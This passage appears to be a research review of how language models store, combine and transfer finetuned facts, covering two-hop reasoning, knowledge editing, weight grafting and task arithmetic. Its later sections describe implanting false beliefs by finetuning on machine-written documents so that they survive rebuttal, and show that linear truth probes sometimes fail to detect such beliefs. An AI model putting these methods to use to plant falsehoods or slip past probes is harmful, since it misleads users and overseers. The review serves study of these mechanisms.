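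*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that putting the learned weights of a single attention head from a late checkpoint into earlier versions of the model changed the difference between two answer scores from negative to positive in every early checkpoint. The improvement was incomplete and varied with model size, so the head was partly sufficient. A further test of the selective grafts used by Nief and colleagues could apply the new weights only at the last token, where the downstream scores for two-hop questions were high.

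### When facts come first but extraction fails

Other researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis with different data. Their results suggest that knowing a fact before seeing its implication is often not enough.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model pretrained on synthetic biographies reached more than 99% accuracy on the first token of the facts in them. The researchers then trained it to answer questions about half of the people. Its accuracy was close to zero on questions about the other half, even though it had memorised their facts too. The model had learned the facts first, which is the favourable order, but it didn't learn a way of extracting them that carried over to other people. It did much better when pretraining had included varied versions of the biographies. Feng's OLMo generalised after seeing its dax facts in only one wording, but ordinary pretraining had already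 taught it about names and cities.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical account of such failures. It shows that finetuning a simple transformer must cover enough of the combinations of relation and wording in which pretraining presented the facts, though it needn't revisit every fact. With too little coverage, facts can remain in the weights without being retrievable by the new kind of prompt. The dax experiment is an easy case by this standard, because it has one relation and one wording, and its training names are likely to cover nearly all the cities.

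How a model represents a fact also seems to matter. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new relations from facts learned in pretraining by giving each answer an arbitrary label, much as Feng and colleagues gave each city an animal. If Europe's label is the crab, Paris and Munich should both get the crab. Mehri and Schütze finetuned the model on some places, using sentences about emblems in an imaginary novel, and tested it on the others. They never told the model the rule or mentioned continents.

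Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations in eleven models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned all its training examples, but success on the held-out subjects varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of this success was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the subject's activations before finetuning. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success on held-out subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects.

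This supports the idea that training on implications can teach a model to use facts it already knows, but counts against the suggestion that the form in which the model stored them hardly matters. Learning the shared link may be easier than memorising each example when a linear readout is easy, but harder when it isn't. However, the evidence is correlational, and the experiment didn't involve moving weights. The model also knew the facts before finetuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether the new labels would extend to places learned afterwards, as in the data-order experiment.

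### The same arithmetic with documents and tools

The closest extension of the graft itself comes from Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. They wanted models to learn from new documents without repeating expensive reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. First they finetuned a Qwen model of seven billion weights on a set of source documents, and then they used reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them from memory. They subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it and added the difference to a copy finetuned on other documents:

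$$W_{\mathrm{final}} = W_{\mathrm{target\ docs}} + (W_{\mathrm{source\ docs,\,RL}} - W_{\mathrm{source\ docs}}).$$

This formula is the same as the counterfactual graft's, except that documents replace the dax facts and question answering replaces implications. The test is harder in one respect, because the target documents contain new material rather than the same names and cities in new pairs.

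The transfer raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% on questions about single Wikipedia passages, with the passage removed from the prompt, and from 30.1% to 38.1% on long documents. In a third test, Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on film-related software tools, then transferred the weight change to models that had studied tools from 20 other categories. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

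Tang and colleagues also found signs of the memorisation that affected the dax graft. Doubling the number of source documents from 50 to 100 in one round of training slightly lowered accuracy on the single passages, from 50.8% to 49.9%. Splitting the same 100 documents into two rounds, and starting the second with the weight change from the first, gave the 56.9%. They think that changing the documents partway keeps the weight change from becoming tied to particular content. For the dax facts, it could be worth training on implications in several rounds, with the names reshuffled each time.

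The timing of the transfer also mattered. On ten long documents, the model scored 44.6% when the weight change was added after the model had learned the new material, 36.5% when the change was added before, and 32.9% without it. In Feng's data-order test, the model acquired the ability before learning the new facts and could still use it, but it was finetuned on only 20 short sentences, which probably disturbed the rest of the weights much less.

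Tang and colleagues say the transfer works because the weight changes from learning documents and from reinforcement learning are nearly at right angles to each other. This is weaker support than it may seem, because right angles make it less likely that adding one change will damage the other but don't indicate whether the added change will use the new knowledge. In the toy network, the changes to $A$ and $B$ are in different matrices and so are exactly at right angles, yet $B_{\mathrm{city}}$ is useless without the cities that $A$ supplies, and $B_{\mathrm{name}}$, which is also at right angles to $A$, gives the wrong answer. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) warns that adding a change does cause damage when the two models have drifted far apart.

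The gains don't show how much of what moved is an ability to use stored facts, either. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to answer in the expected style or to guess better, and the Qwen model already answered 32.7% of the single-passage questions correctly without studying the passages. A simple check would be to add the weight change to the Qwen model that hadn't studied the passages. If its accuracy rose nearly as much as it did for the model that had, most of the gain would have little to do with the new facts.

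## Why do models often know a fact but miss its implications?

A model can recall a finetuned fact perfectly and still fail questions that depend on it. In the grafting experiments, OLMo-7b learned a link from cities to animals that also worked for new people. In many other experiments, the model doesn't form such a link or can't use what it has learned. Some models can't even infer "B is A" after learning "A is B".

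### Facts that work in one direction

A model that learns the sentence "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo" may complete "John Doe is" correctly but fail on "The mayor of Tokyo is", even though this needs no further knowledge. In a 2023 paper, Berglund and colleagues named this failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have found it in models finetuned on invented facts and in models pretrained on synthetic or natural text, so it isn't a side effect of finetuning.

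The simplest weight change shows why a fact might work in only one direction. Let $a$ be the activation for John Doe and $b$ the one for Tokyo, with $a$ and $b$ of length 1 and nearly at right angles. Adding $ba^\top$ to a matrix has these effects:

$$(ba^\top)\,a = b, \qquad (ba^\top)\,b = \langle a, b\rangle\, b \approx 0 .$$

The model can now recall Tokyo when given John Doe, but it can't do the reverse. That would need a separate change, $ab^\top$, which training on the sentence doesn't reward. Real models are more complicated, but they also learn to predict later words from earlier ones.

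### What should change after an edit

Researchers who edit facts met the same problem on a larger scale, and two benchmarks now measure it. MQuAKE, from 2023, contains more than 3,000 cases. In one, the researchers change the sport that Mark Trumbo plays and then ask which country his sport comes from. RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests the "ripple effects" of an edit on related facts.

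The table gives results from *ACE* on a subset of MQuAKE that the unedited models could answer. PMET is another method that edits MLPs, and ACE builds on it.

| Method | GPT-J: edited fact | GPT-J: multi-hop | Qwen3-8B: edited fact | Qwen3-8B: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 98.4% | 3.5% | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| ROME | 64.2% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 62.8% | 38.6% | 53.6% | 18.7% |
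| PMET | 81.6% | 37.0% | 75.6% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 99.8% | 46.5% | 99.4% | 58.2% |

ACE chooses its layers by attribution, which means scoring each neuron by its effect on the answer. If $v$ is what a neuron adds to the residual stream and $x$ is the rest of the stream, the score for an answer $w$ is

$$\log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x).$$

Neurons with high scores supply the answer directly. Others contribute little to the answer themselves but activate the neurons that supply it, and ACE edits layers containing each kind. Disabling the top 100 activating neurons in two GPT-J layers reduced performance by 46.2% and 61.9%. In the next three layers, the number of active answer neurons fell from 28 to 6, 16 to 4, and 33 to 7.

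ACE's improvement is real but smaller than the headline figures, which compare it with PMET. MEMIT did better than PMET on GPT-J, and ROME did better than PMET on Qwen3-8B. When only one fact in the chain had changed, MEMIT scored 64.3% on GPT-J and ACE scored 45.3%. The map of layers also needs checking, because the paper places GPT-J's answer layers at 28 to 30 and GPT-J has only 28 layers. These scores also don't measure out-of-context reasoning in the narrow sense, because the prompts encouraged written reasoning.

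### Two new facts, and no way to join them

Balesni and colleagues compared reasoning with and without written steps. They invented 693 chains of two facts, each giving a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data presented each fact as a question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

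Researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, they scored at chance on the 243 held-out chains of facts, even after training on 450 similar chains.

Strict scoring can't explain this failure. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions, and the two were nearly identical throughout training. If the right city had become even slightly more likely, the right answers should have had a lower loss than the shuffled ones.

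The order in which the facts are stored doesn't seem to explain the failure either. If the models had stored facts in random layers, about half of the chains would have had their first hop in an earlier layer than their second, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Forcing the facts into the intended order, in the experiment with layers 0 to 12 and 12 to 24, didn't help. Balesni and colleagues also added a training term that pushed the activation at layer 10 towards the spouse's name. The models learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

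The models succeeded under three conditions:

- both facts were in the prompt, even among facts about ten other chains;
- both facts had appeared together in the same training document;
- the first fact was new, but the second came from pretraining.

In the second case, the model may succeed without making two hops, because when Russ, Hay and Showing appear in one document, it can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. Unrelated material between the two facts weakened the effect. With facts about ten other chains in between, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss stayed better than chance.

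The third condition resembles the experiments of Feng and colleagues. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language. They asked Llama about real properties of those languages and the other things the facts named. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real properties. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, which is far from reliable but clearly above chance. If it could succeed only where it knew the real property, it did so in at most about a third of those cases.

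### Why the upper layers can't use the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on data they controlled completely. The data contained 40,000 facts about 2,000 meaningless entities, and 273,600 two-hop chains built from only 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own. The study calls these facts "out of distribution", even though the model had learned them.

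The table shows accuracy on new chains. The last column is for a modified design in which the top four layers share weights with the bottom four.

| First hop appeared in training chains | Second hop appeared in training chains | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | Almost 0% | 97% |
| No | No | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model failed whenever it had seen the second fact only on its own. For example, one chain goes from the song "Imagine" to its performer, John Lennon, and then to his spouse, Yoko Ono. When the model trains on the single fact about Lennon's spouse, its lower layers find "Yoko Ono" and its upper layers only convert that into an output. In the chain, the lower layers find Lennon, so the upper layers must look up his spouse, which they have never had to do for this fact.

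Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. On single facts, a linear function could predict the final activation almost perfectly from the activation at layer 5, but it did much worse on chains. Blocking attention from the relation's token to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts, but blocking the corresponding attention in chains cut accuracy to nearly zero. In the most direct test, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, feeding those layers activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed chains rose substantially, although this training included no new chains.

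They say the upper layers learned to map rather than to reason. A simpler explanation may be that those layers lack a copy of the fact. This is the drawback of separate lookup tables for each hop, which Ravfogel and colleagues had described in theory.

The looped design avoids the second copy by running the same four layers twice. The first pass retrieves Lennon, and the second takes that output and retrieves his spouse. This works only if the activation for a retrieved Lennon is similar enough to the activation for a Lennon named in the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

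Giving the upper layers the facts without sharing weights was less effective. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper four layers on the raw vectors of entities and relations, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chains where only the second hop had been missing. But it was about 4% where both hops had been missing, and it fell to about 6% where only the first hop had been missing.

The size of the looped model's advantage is uncertain, since its accuracy in the hardest case is about 60% in an appendix but 84% in the main results. The design also helped on sentences based on real facts, where a GPT-style model with the loop answered 79% of chains with an unpractised second hop and 66% with two unpractised hops. These models had the loop from the start, so the results don't show how to repair a pretrained model that lacks one.

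### One mechanism for good and bad inferences

Models also draw unwanted implications. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that wanted and unwanted implications come from the same process. They finetuned five models on invented people, each of whom had one of five attributes, such as living in Paris. For a fifth of the people, the training set also gave a second attribute that always went with the first. They then tested whether the models could supply the second attribute for everyone else.

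When the second attribute was the city's real language, the right answer's mean rank was between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is the top. But the models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language or a profession with a colour. Half of the 20 mean ranks for these pairings were below 1. Ordering the whole list of five first attributes and five second attributes at random would give a mean rank of 4.5. A fairer baseline is 2, the expected rank if a model places all the second attributes above the first attributes but orders them at random. Some results, such as 1.64 and 1.84 for professions and colours, are only slightly better than that.

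Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations, but Feng and colleagues counted much the same behaviour as success when "dax Tokyo" led to "wug the tiger". The inference is valid if the pairing holds outside the training set, and the training set alone doesn't show whether it does.

To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a one-layer attention model. Consider a grid of scores with a row for Paris, a row for French, and a column each for Alice and Raul. Training says that both live in Paris and that Alice speaks French, but leaves Raul's language open:

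$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

If training favours the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, $3 + x^2$, then $x = 0$ and the model learns nothing about Raul's French. If it favours the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the answer changes. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|M\|_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2(1-x) = 4 + (1-x)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = 1$. The cheapest matrix now gives Raul the same language as Alice.

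Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent favours the first solution when the attention head's value and output matrices form a single matrix, and the second when they are separate, as they are in real transformers. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions. With separate matrices, the score of the right implication exceeds that of any wrong answer by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right\},$$

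where, for each fact, $m_{\text{train}}$ people have both attributes in the training set and $m_{\text{test}}$ have only the first. With a fifth of the people in the first group, this is 0.5, compared with at least 1 for the trained statements. Even one complete example per fact makes it positive.

This model learns that people who share one attribute share another, without ever retrieving Paris and then looking up French as its language. The theory therefore covers cases in which training shows both attributes for some people. It doesn't explain how OLMo-7b could name the language of Grace Miller's city after finetuning only on where people live.

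### Adding the same vector every time

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give an explanation that relies more on what the model already knows. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on a single MLP layer and recorded what the finetuning added to the activations. For most tasks, the additions on different words pointed along nearly the same line, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In one task, a model trained to choose safe options could later describe itself as cautious, and several of the words closest to the added vector meant "cautious" or "reduce".

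They then dropped LoRA and trained a single vector to add to the activations. On tasks without a hidden trigger, this worked as well as LoRA or better. Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of caution, or of London, that other parts of the network can use. Finetuning only has to activate it, and the implications follow.

In the task about a disguised city, each model had only one city to learn, and the vector acted only at that city's codename. Teaching a model where 20 people live takes a different vector for each name, which a sum of outer products can provide. With that extension, the account fits the first-hop experiments well. If the name "Grace Miller" produces something close enough to the model's usual representation of Paris, the later layers can process it like any other mention of Paris.

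Neither account predicts which existing facts a model can build on. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support further learning "active" and facts that a model can only recall "inert". If one of their finetuned models wrongly gives Munich the zebra, the label for Asia, the implied answer is Asia. Across such mistakes, the implied answer was more often among a linear probe's top choices for the subject than among the pretrained model's own. The models seem to have built on what was easy to read from the activations, even where they could have recalled a better answer.

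### Do the positive and negative results conflict?

The table sets the main two-hop results side by side, all without written reasoning.

| Study | Model | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | OLMo-7b | First hop | Mean rank 0.00 among 20 |
| Feng and colleagues | OLMo-7b | Second hop | Mean rank 1.80 among 20 |
| Balesni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | First hop | About 20% correct |
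| Balesni and colleagues | Four pretrained models | Both hops | Chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 layers, from scratch | Everything, second hop never in a chain | Almost 0% |

Studies disagree mostly because they test different cases. Pretrained models can often answer a two-hop question when only the first hop is new, but they fail when both are new. Balesni and colleagues found both results in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and their preliminary tests showed that the learning rate, the number of epochs and the use of rewordings didn't explain the difference. However, they don't report varying the size of the dataset, and the model succeeded on datasets of about 20 facts each but failed on one with 693 chains.

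A mean rank of 0.00 means that OLMo-7b put the right language first every time, so using ranks can't explain the gap between that and Llama's 20%. The questions are a more likely cause. Llama answered 63 kinds, including questions about the years in which programming languages came out, and its accuracy varied widely between them. Using ranks could matter more for new second hops, since a model with a mean rank of 1.80 could have put the right answer first anywhere from 0% to about 90% of the time.

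That second-hop result is also the hardest to reconcile with the results from the small transformer. OLMo-7b had learned the mayors only as single facts, so its upper layers should have been unable to use them, yet it ranked the right mayor far above chance. The length of training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained the small transformer for 3.5 million steps, long enough for the lower layers to take over the lookup. OLMo-7b had little more than 20 updates, and ordinary finetuning left a usable copy of the mayors in its last 8 layers. Nobody has tested this explanation by tracking a new second-hop fact through much longer finetuning.

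The entity in the middle of the chain may also matter. In both of OLMo-7b's tasks, it was a real city that had appeared in many sentences during pretraining. In the failed experiment with four models, it was an invented person such as Hay, who appeared in the training data only as someone's spouse and as someone born somewhere. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to produce such a name as an answer in a form that it can't use to look up the next fact. Shi's results fit this explanation. Moving an activation towards that of a real country improved two-hop answers, whereas moving activations towards invented spouses had not helped with new questions.

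These experiments don't show whether the models failed because the facts were new or because the entities were unfamiliar. One could test this by teaching a model that Grace Miller lives in Paris and that the mayor of Paris is Ethan Parker, then asking for the mayor of Grace Miller's city. Both facts would be new, but the model would already know Paris well. If it answered correctly, that would suggest the earlier models failed because the spouses were invented. If it didn't, that would favour the explanation from the small transformer, where even familiar entities didn't help if the second fact had never appeared in a chain.

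## Are false facts held in the same way as true ones?

Most of the facts in these experiments concerned invented people, so nothing the model had learned earlier contradicted them. A false fact has a rival. If researchers want a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, its weights already favour 350°F, and training can either cancel that answer or outweigh it. Suppose a matrix stores the true answer as $v_{350}k^\top$, where $k$ has length 1. Training could add $(v_{450} - v_{350})k^\top$ or $2v_{450}k^\top$, so that the input $k$ now produces

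$$v_{450} \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{350} + 2v_{450}.$$

Both models answer 450°F, but the second still contains the true fact at full strength.

There are three main ways to make a model assert something false, and they do very different things to the weights.

| Method | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in the prompt | Activations only | At the statement's tokens and the tokens after it |
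| Editing, as in ROME or AlphaEdit | A few weight matrices | In MLPs that the researcher picks beforehand |
| Finetuning on many documents | All the weights left free to train | Wherever training finds it useful |

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that a country had the wrong capital, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the country's capital. Across 62,992 pairings of countries with wrong capitals, Pythia-1.4b gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the true capital 43% of the time. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the pretraining text, and larger models gave it more often overall.

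To find out what determines which city the model gives, Yu and colleagues converted each attention head's output into a score for each of the two cities. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the true capital. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 86.2% of the time and the true capital 4% of the time.

These results don't establish that this head stores capitals. A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just switching it off, so the head works against whatever it used to support. Strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only to 50%. The same settings also failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, where both the true answers and the prompt's answers became rarer.

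Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases, although it completed all of these sentences correctly without the redefinition. Two attention heads in late layers contributed most to the true answer, "Apple", by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. Disabling both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five instead raised the share to 50%.

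*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirms that some heads specialise in this way in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. However, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) finds that the same heads suppress the true answer when the prompt contains it instead of a false one. They seem to suppress copying from the prompt, whether the copied word is true or false. A head can therefore determine which answer the model outputs without storing either, and "Apple" remains in the weights even when the model outputs "Google".

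### Documents that take a falsehood for granted

Document finetuning is meant to give a false fact the kind of support true facts get in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. They used LoRA to finetune Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

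The other methods used the same description in different forms. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model separately.

Slocum and colleagues call their measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

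- Generality is whether the model uses the fact when a task only indirectly calls for it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had a second model argue against it for four turns.
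- The last part compares the model's activations on the implanted statement with its activations on true statements.

Prompting and document finetuning both did well on generality, while AlphaEdit did poorly. When challenged, the prompted model often stopped asserting the false fact, but the document-finetuned model usually kept asserting it. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases.

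AlphaEdit fails partly because it links one subject to one object, and a story with causes and consequences doesn't break up neatly into such links. Slocum and colleagues tried many more rewordings of each claim without consistent improvement, so a lack of data doesn't seem to explain the failure. We can't learn much from this comparison about how well AlphaEdit implants a simple fact.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved indirect uses of the fact, which are harder than recall. Zhang, Li and Wu found that training texts which conveyed a fact indirectly changed which layers carried it. Varied documents may therefore put a false fact in more useful layers, although Slocum and colleagues didn't test this.

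### How plausibility changes the result

The 24 facts fall into four groups, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
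| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Document finetuning worked least well on the egregious errors. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The success rate on later events needs careful interpretation, because the original model often found the false version plausible already. The true events were surprising, and in the false versions, they hadn't happened.

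Before any training, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability predicted the success of document finetuning fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. False facts usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the less plausible ones needed more. For one egregious fact, the model gave the false version 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated ones.

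When every document began with a notice that its content was false, the model still adopted all but the egregious facts about as readily as before. But when Slocum and colleagues trained it on chats with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true, it stopped asserting them once they removed the instruction. They suspect that this training changed parts of the model involved in role-play and did not affect its ordinary answers. If so, the weights can store the same false statement in at least two forms, depending on its context in training.

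### What a truth probe can miss

A linear truth probe looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Given an activation $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\langle w, h\rangle + c)}},$$

and training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $c$ until the labels come out right on statements whose truth the researchers know. Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe at layer 35 of Llama, on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted facts. A pair counted as a success only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false, which would happen a quarter of the time if the probe guessed at random.

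Both document finetuning and prompting had high success rates, except on the egregious facts. The prompting result matters more for questions about storage, because prompting changes no weights, yet the model's activations on the false statement still resembled those on true ones. Such a resemblance therefore can't show that the weights hold the false fact, let alone that they hold it in the same place as true ones.

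In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any shared difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes still detected most of the false facts but missed all the later events and three of the five earlier ones.

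Slocum and colleagues describe the missed facts as linearly indistinguishable from true ones, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The test shows that a direction learned from other topics doesn't separate these facts from true ones, but a direction specific to each fact might still exist. A linear probe also can't find information that depends on a nonlinear combination of features. If true statements had the activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and false ones had $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, no straight line could separate them, although the product of the two numbers would.

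Even when the probe successfully detected false facts, it may have been detecting the style of the training documents rather than any sign that the model treated the facts as false. The machine-written documents contained an unusually large number of words for surprise, and one of the features the probe used responded to how normal a text was.

### Prompts that produce the signs of belief

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined prompting with document finetuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a special tag before the text. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions about it. Training had changed the weights, but the new fact was only in the prompt.

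The belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. After two rebuttals, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models finetuned on documents about a single fact resisted correction better than the trained model did.

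Sutradhar and Roger also used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate activations from the middle layers, taken just after the model had read the fact, into words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong".

| Model | Fact it has just read | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
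| Finetuned on documents about one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | New false fact in the tag | 0.013 |

By this measure, a false fact in the tag looks almost the same as one the model learned from thousands of documents. Only the learned fact is in the weights, so the measure can't show whether a fact is stored there. It also has limits as a measure of belief. The training reduced such words even for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. And in the model trained only on documents, the count of these words for a fact was unrelated to whether the model kept asserting that fact after rebuttals.

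The method's success also depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but mostly by openly following the tag. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### Traces in the weights

Edits leave traces that researchers can find in the weights themselves. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, wrote the edited matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size:

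$$W' = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME adds one outer product to the matrix, and that addition has to be large for the model to give the new answer instead of the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term of the sum pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the leading terms.

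Youssef and colleagues then deleted up to 15 of the largest terms, without access to the original matrix or any information about the edit. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In these cases, the false fact had outweighed whatever produced the original answer, which must have survived in the rest of the matrix or in other layers.

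Researchers have also recovered the new answer from the edited matrix. They trained other weights in the model to name the answer in response to a fixed string of meaningless tokens, using 600 edited matrices as examples. On new ROME edits, this succeeded 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses activations and output probabilities instead of weights, and reports that classifiers can reliably detect edited facts from them across two models and four editing methods.

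However, all of these traces come from the editing, whether the new fact is true or false. Youssef and colleagues give the example of replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany, which is a correct update. ROME would write it into the weights in the same way as a false fact.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove some edits from a matrix and keep others. They trained a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each entry of the leading vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, rather than deleting whole terms. In one test with ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the model's output stayed the same for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with 21% after deleting the leading terms. They conclude that a moderate number of edits occupy largely separate entries. That is plausible, but the multipliers are themselves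 an optimised edit, so they have the same limits as other edits as evidence of location.

There is little direct evidence about where models store false facts learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's average activations on unrelated web text before and after finetuning, and the difference indicated the topic of the implanted fact. So training on a narrow set of documents changes activations even on unrelated text, though mixing in ordinary web pages weakened the effect. This doesn't show which weights store the fact. The closest test of weights is by Nief and colleagues, who found that shuffled film casts depended on new weights at the same two places in the prompt as invented casts did.

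A proper comparison would have to teach true and false facts by the same method. For an event after the training data ends, one copy of a model could be trained on documents saying that Indonesia withdrew its application, and another on documents saying that it didn't. Nothing in the model's earlier training would show which is true, so truth itself shouldn't affect where the answer is stored. For an earlier event, one set of documents would contradict what the model had already learned. Resetting the new weights layer by layer, as Zhang, Li and Wu did, would then show whether the conflict changes where the new fact is stored and whether the old one comes back. Small adapters would make this easier. Slocum and colleagues found that LoRA changes of rank 1, a single outer product per matrix, could implant false facts about as well as their usual rank-64 changes if they trained for ten passes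 through the documents instead of one.

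## Can a weight change be carried over to another version of a model?

When Feng and colleagues grafted a weight change from one copy of OLMo-7b into another, both copies had started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same names and cities. Developers would like to transfer weight changes between models that differ more, for instance to reuse last year's finetuning on this year's model. This often works between closely related versions, but if the models were pretrained separately, simply adding the change usually harms the model that receives it.

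### Task arithmetic

Since 2022, researchers have added and subtracted weight changes like vectors, a practice they call task arithmetic. They finetune separate copies of one pretrained model on different tasks. Adding two of the resulting weight changes to the original model can improve it on both tasks, and subtracting a change makes the model forget that task. Analogies work as well. If task A is to B as C is to D, one can estimate the change for D without any data from D:

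$$\Delta_D \approx \Delta_C + (\Delta_B - \Delta_A).$$

The counterfactual graft has this form. A and C are two sets of facts, and B and D are the same sets with their implications added.

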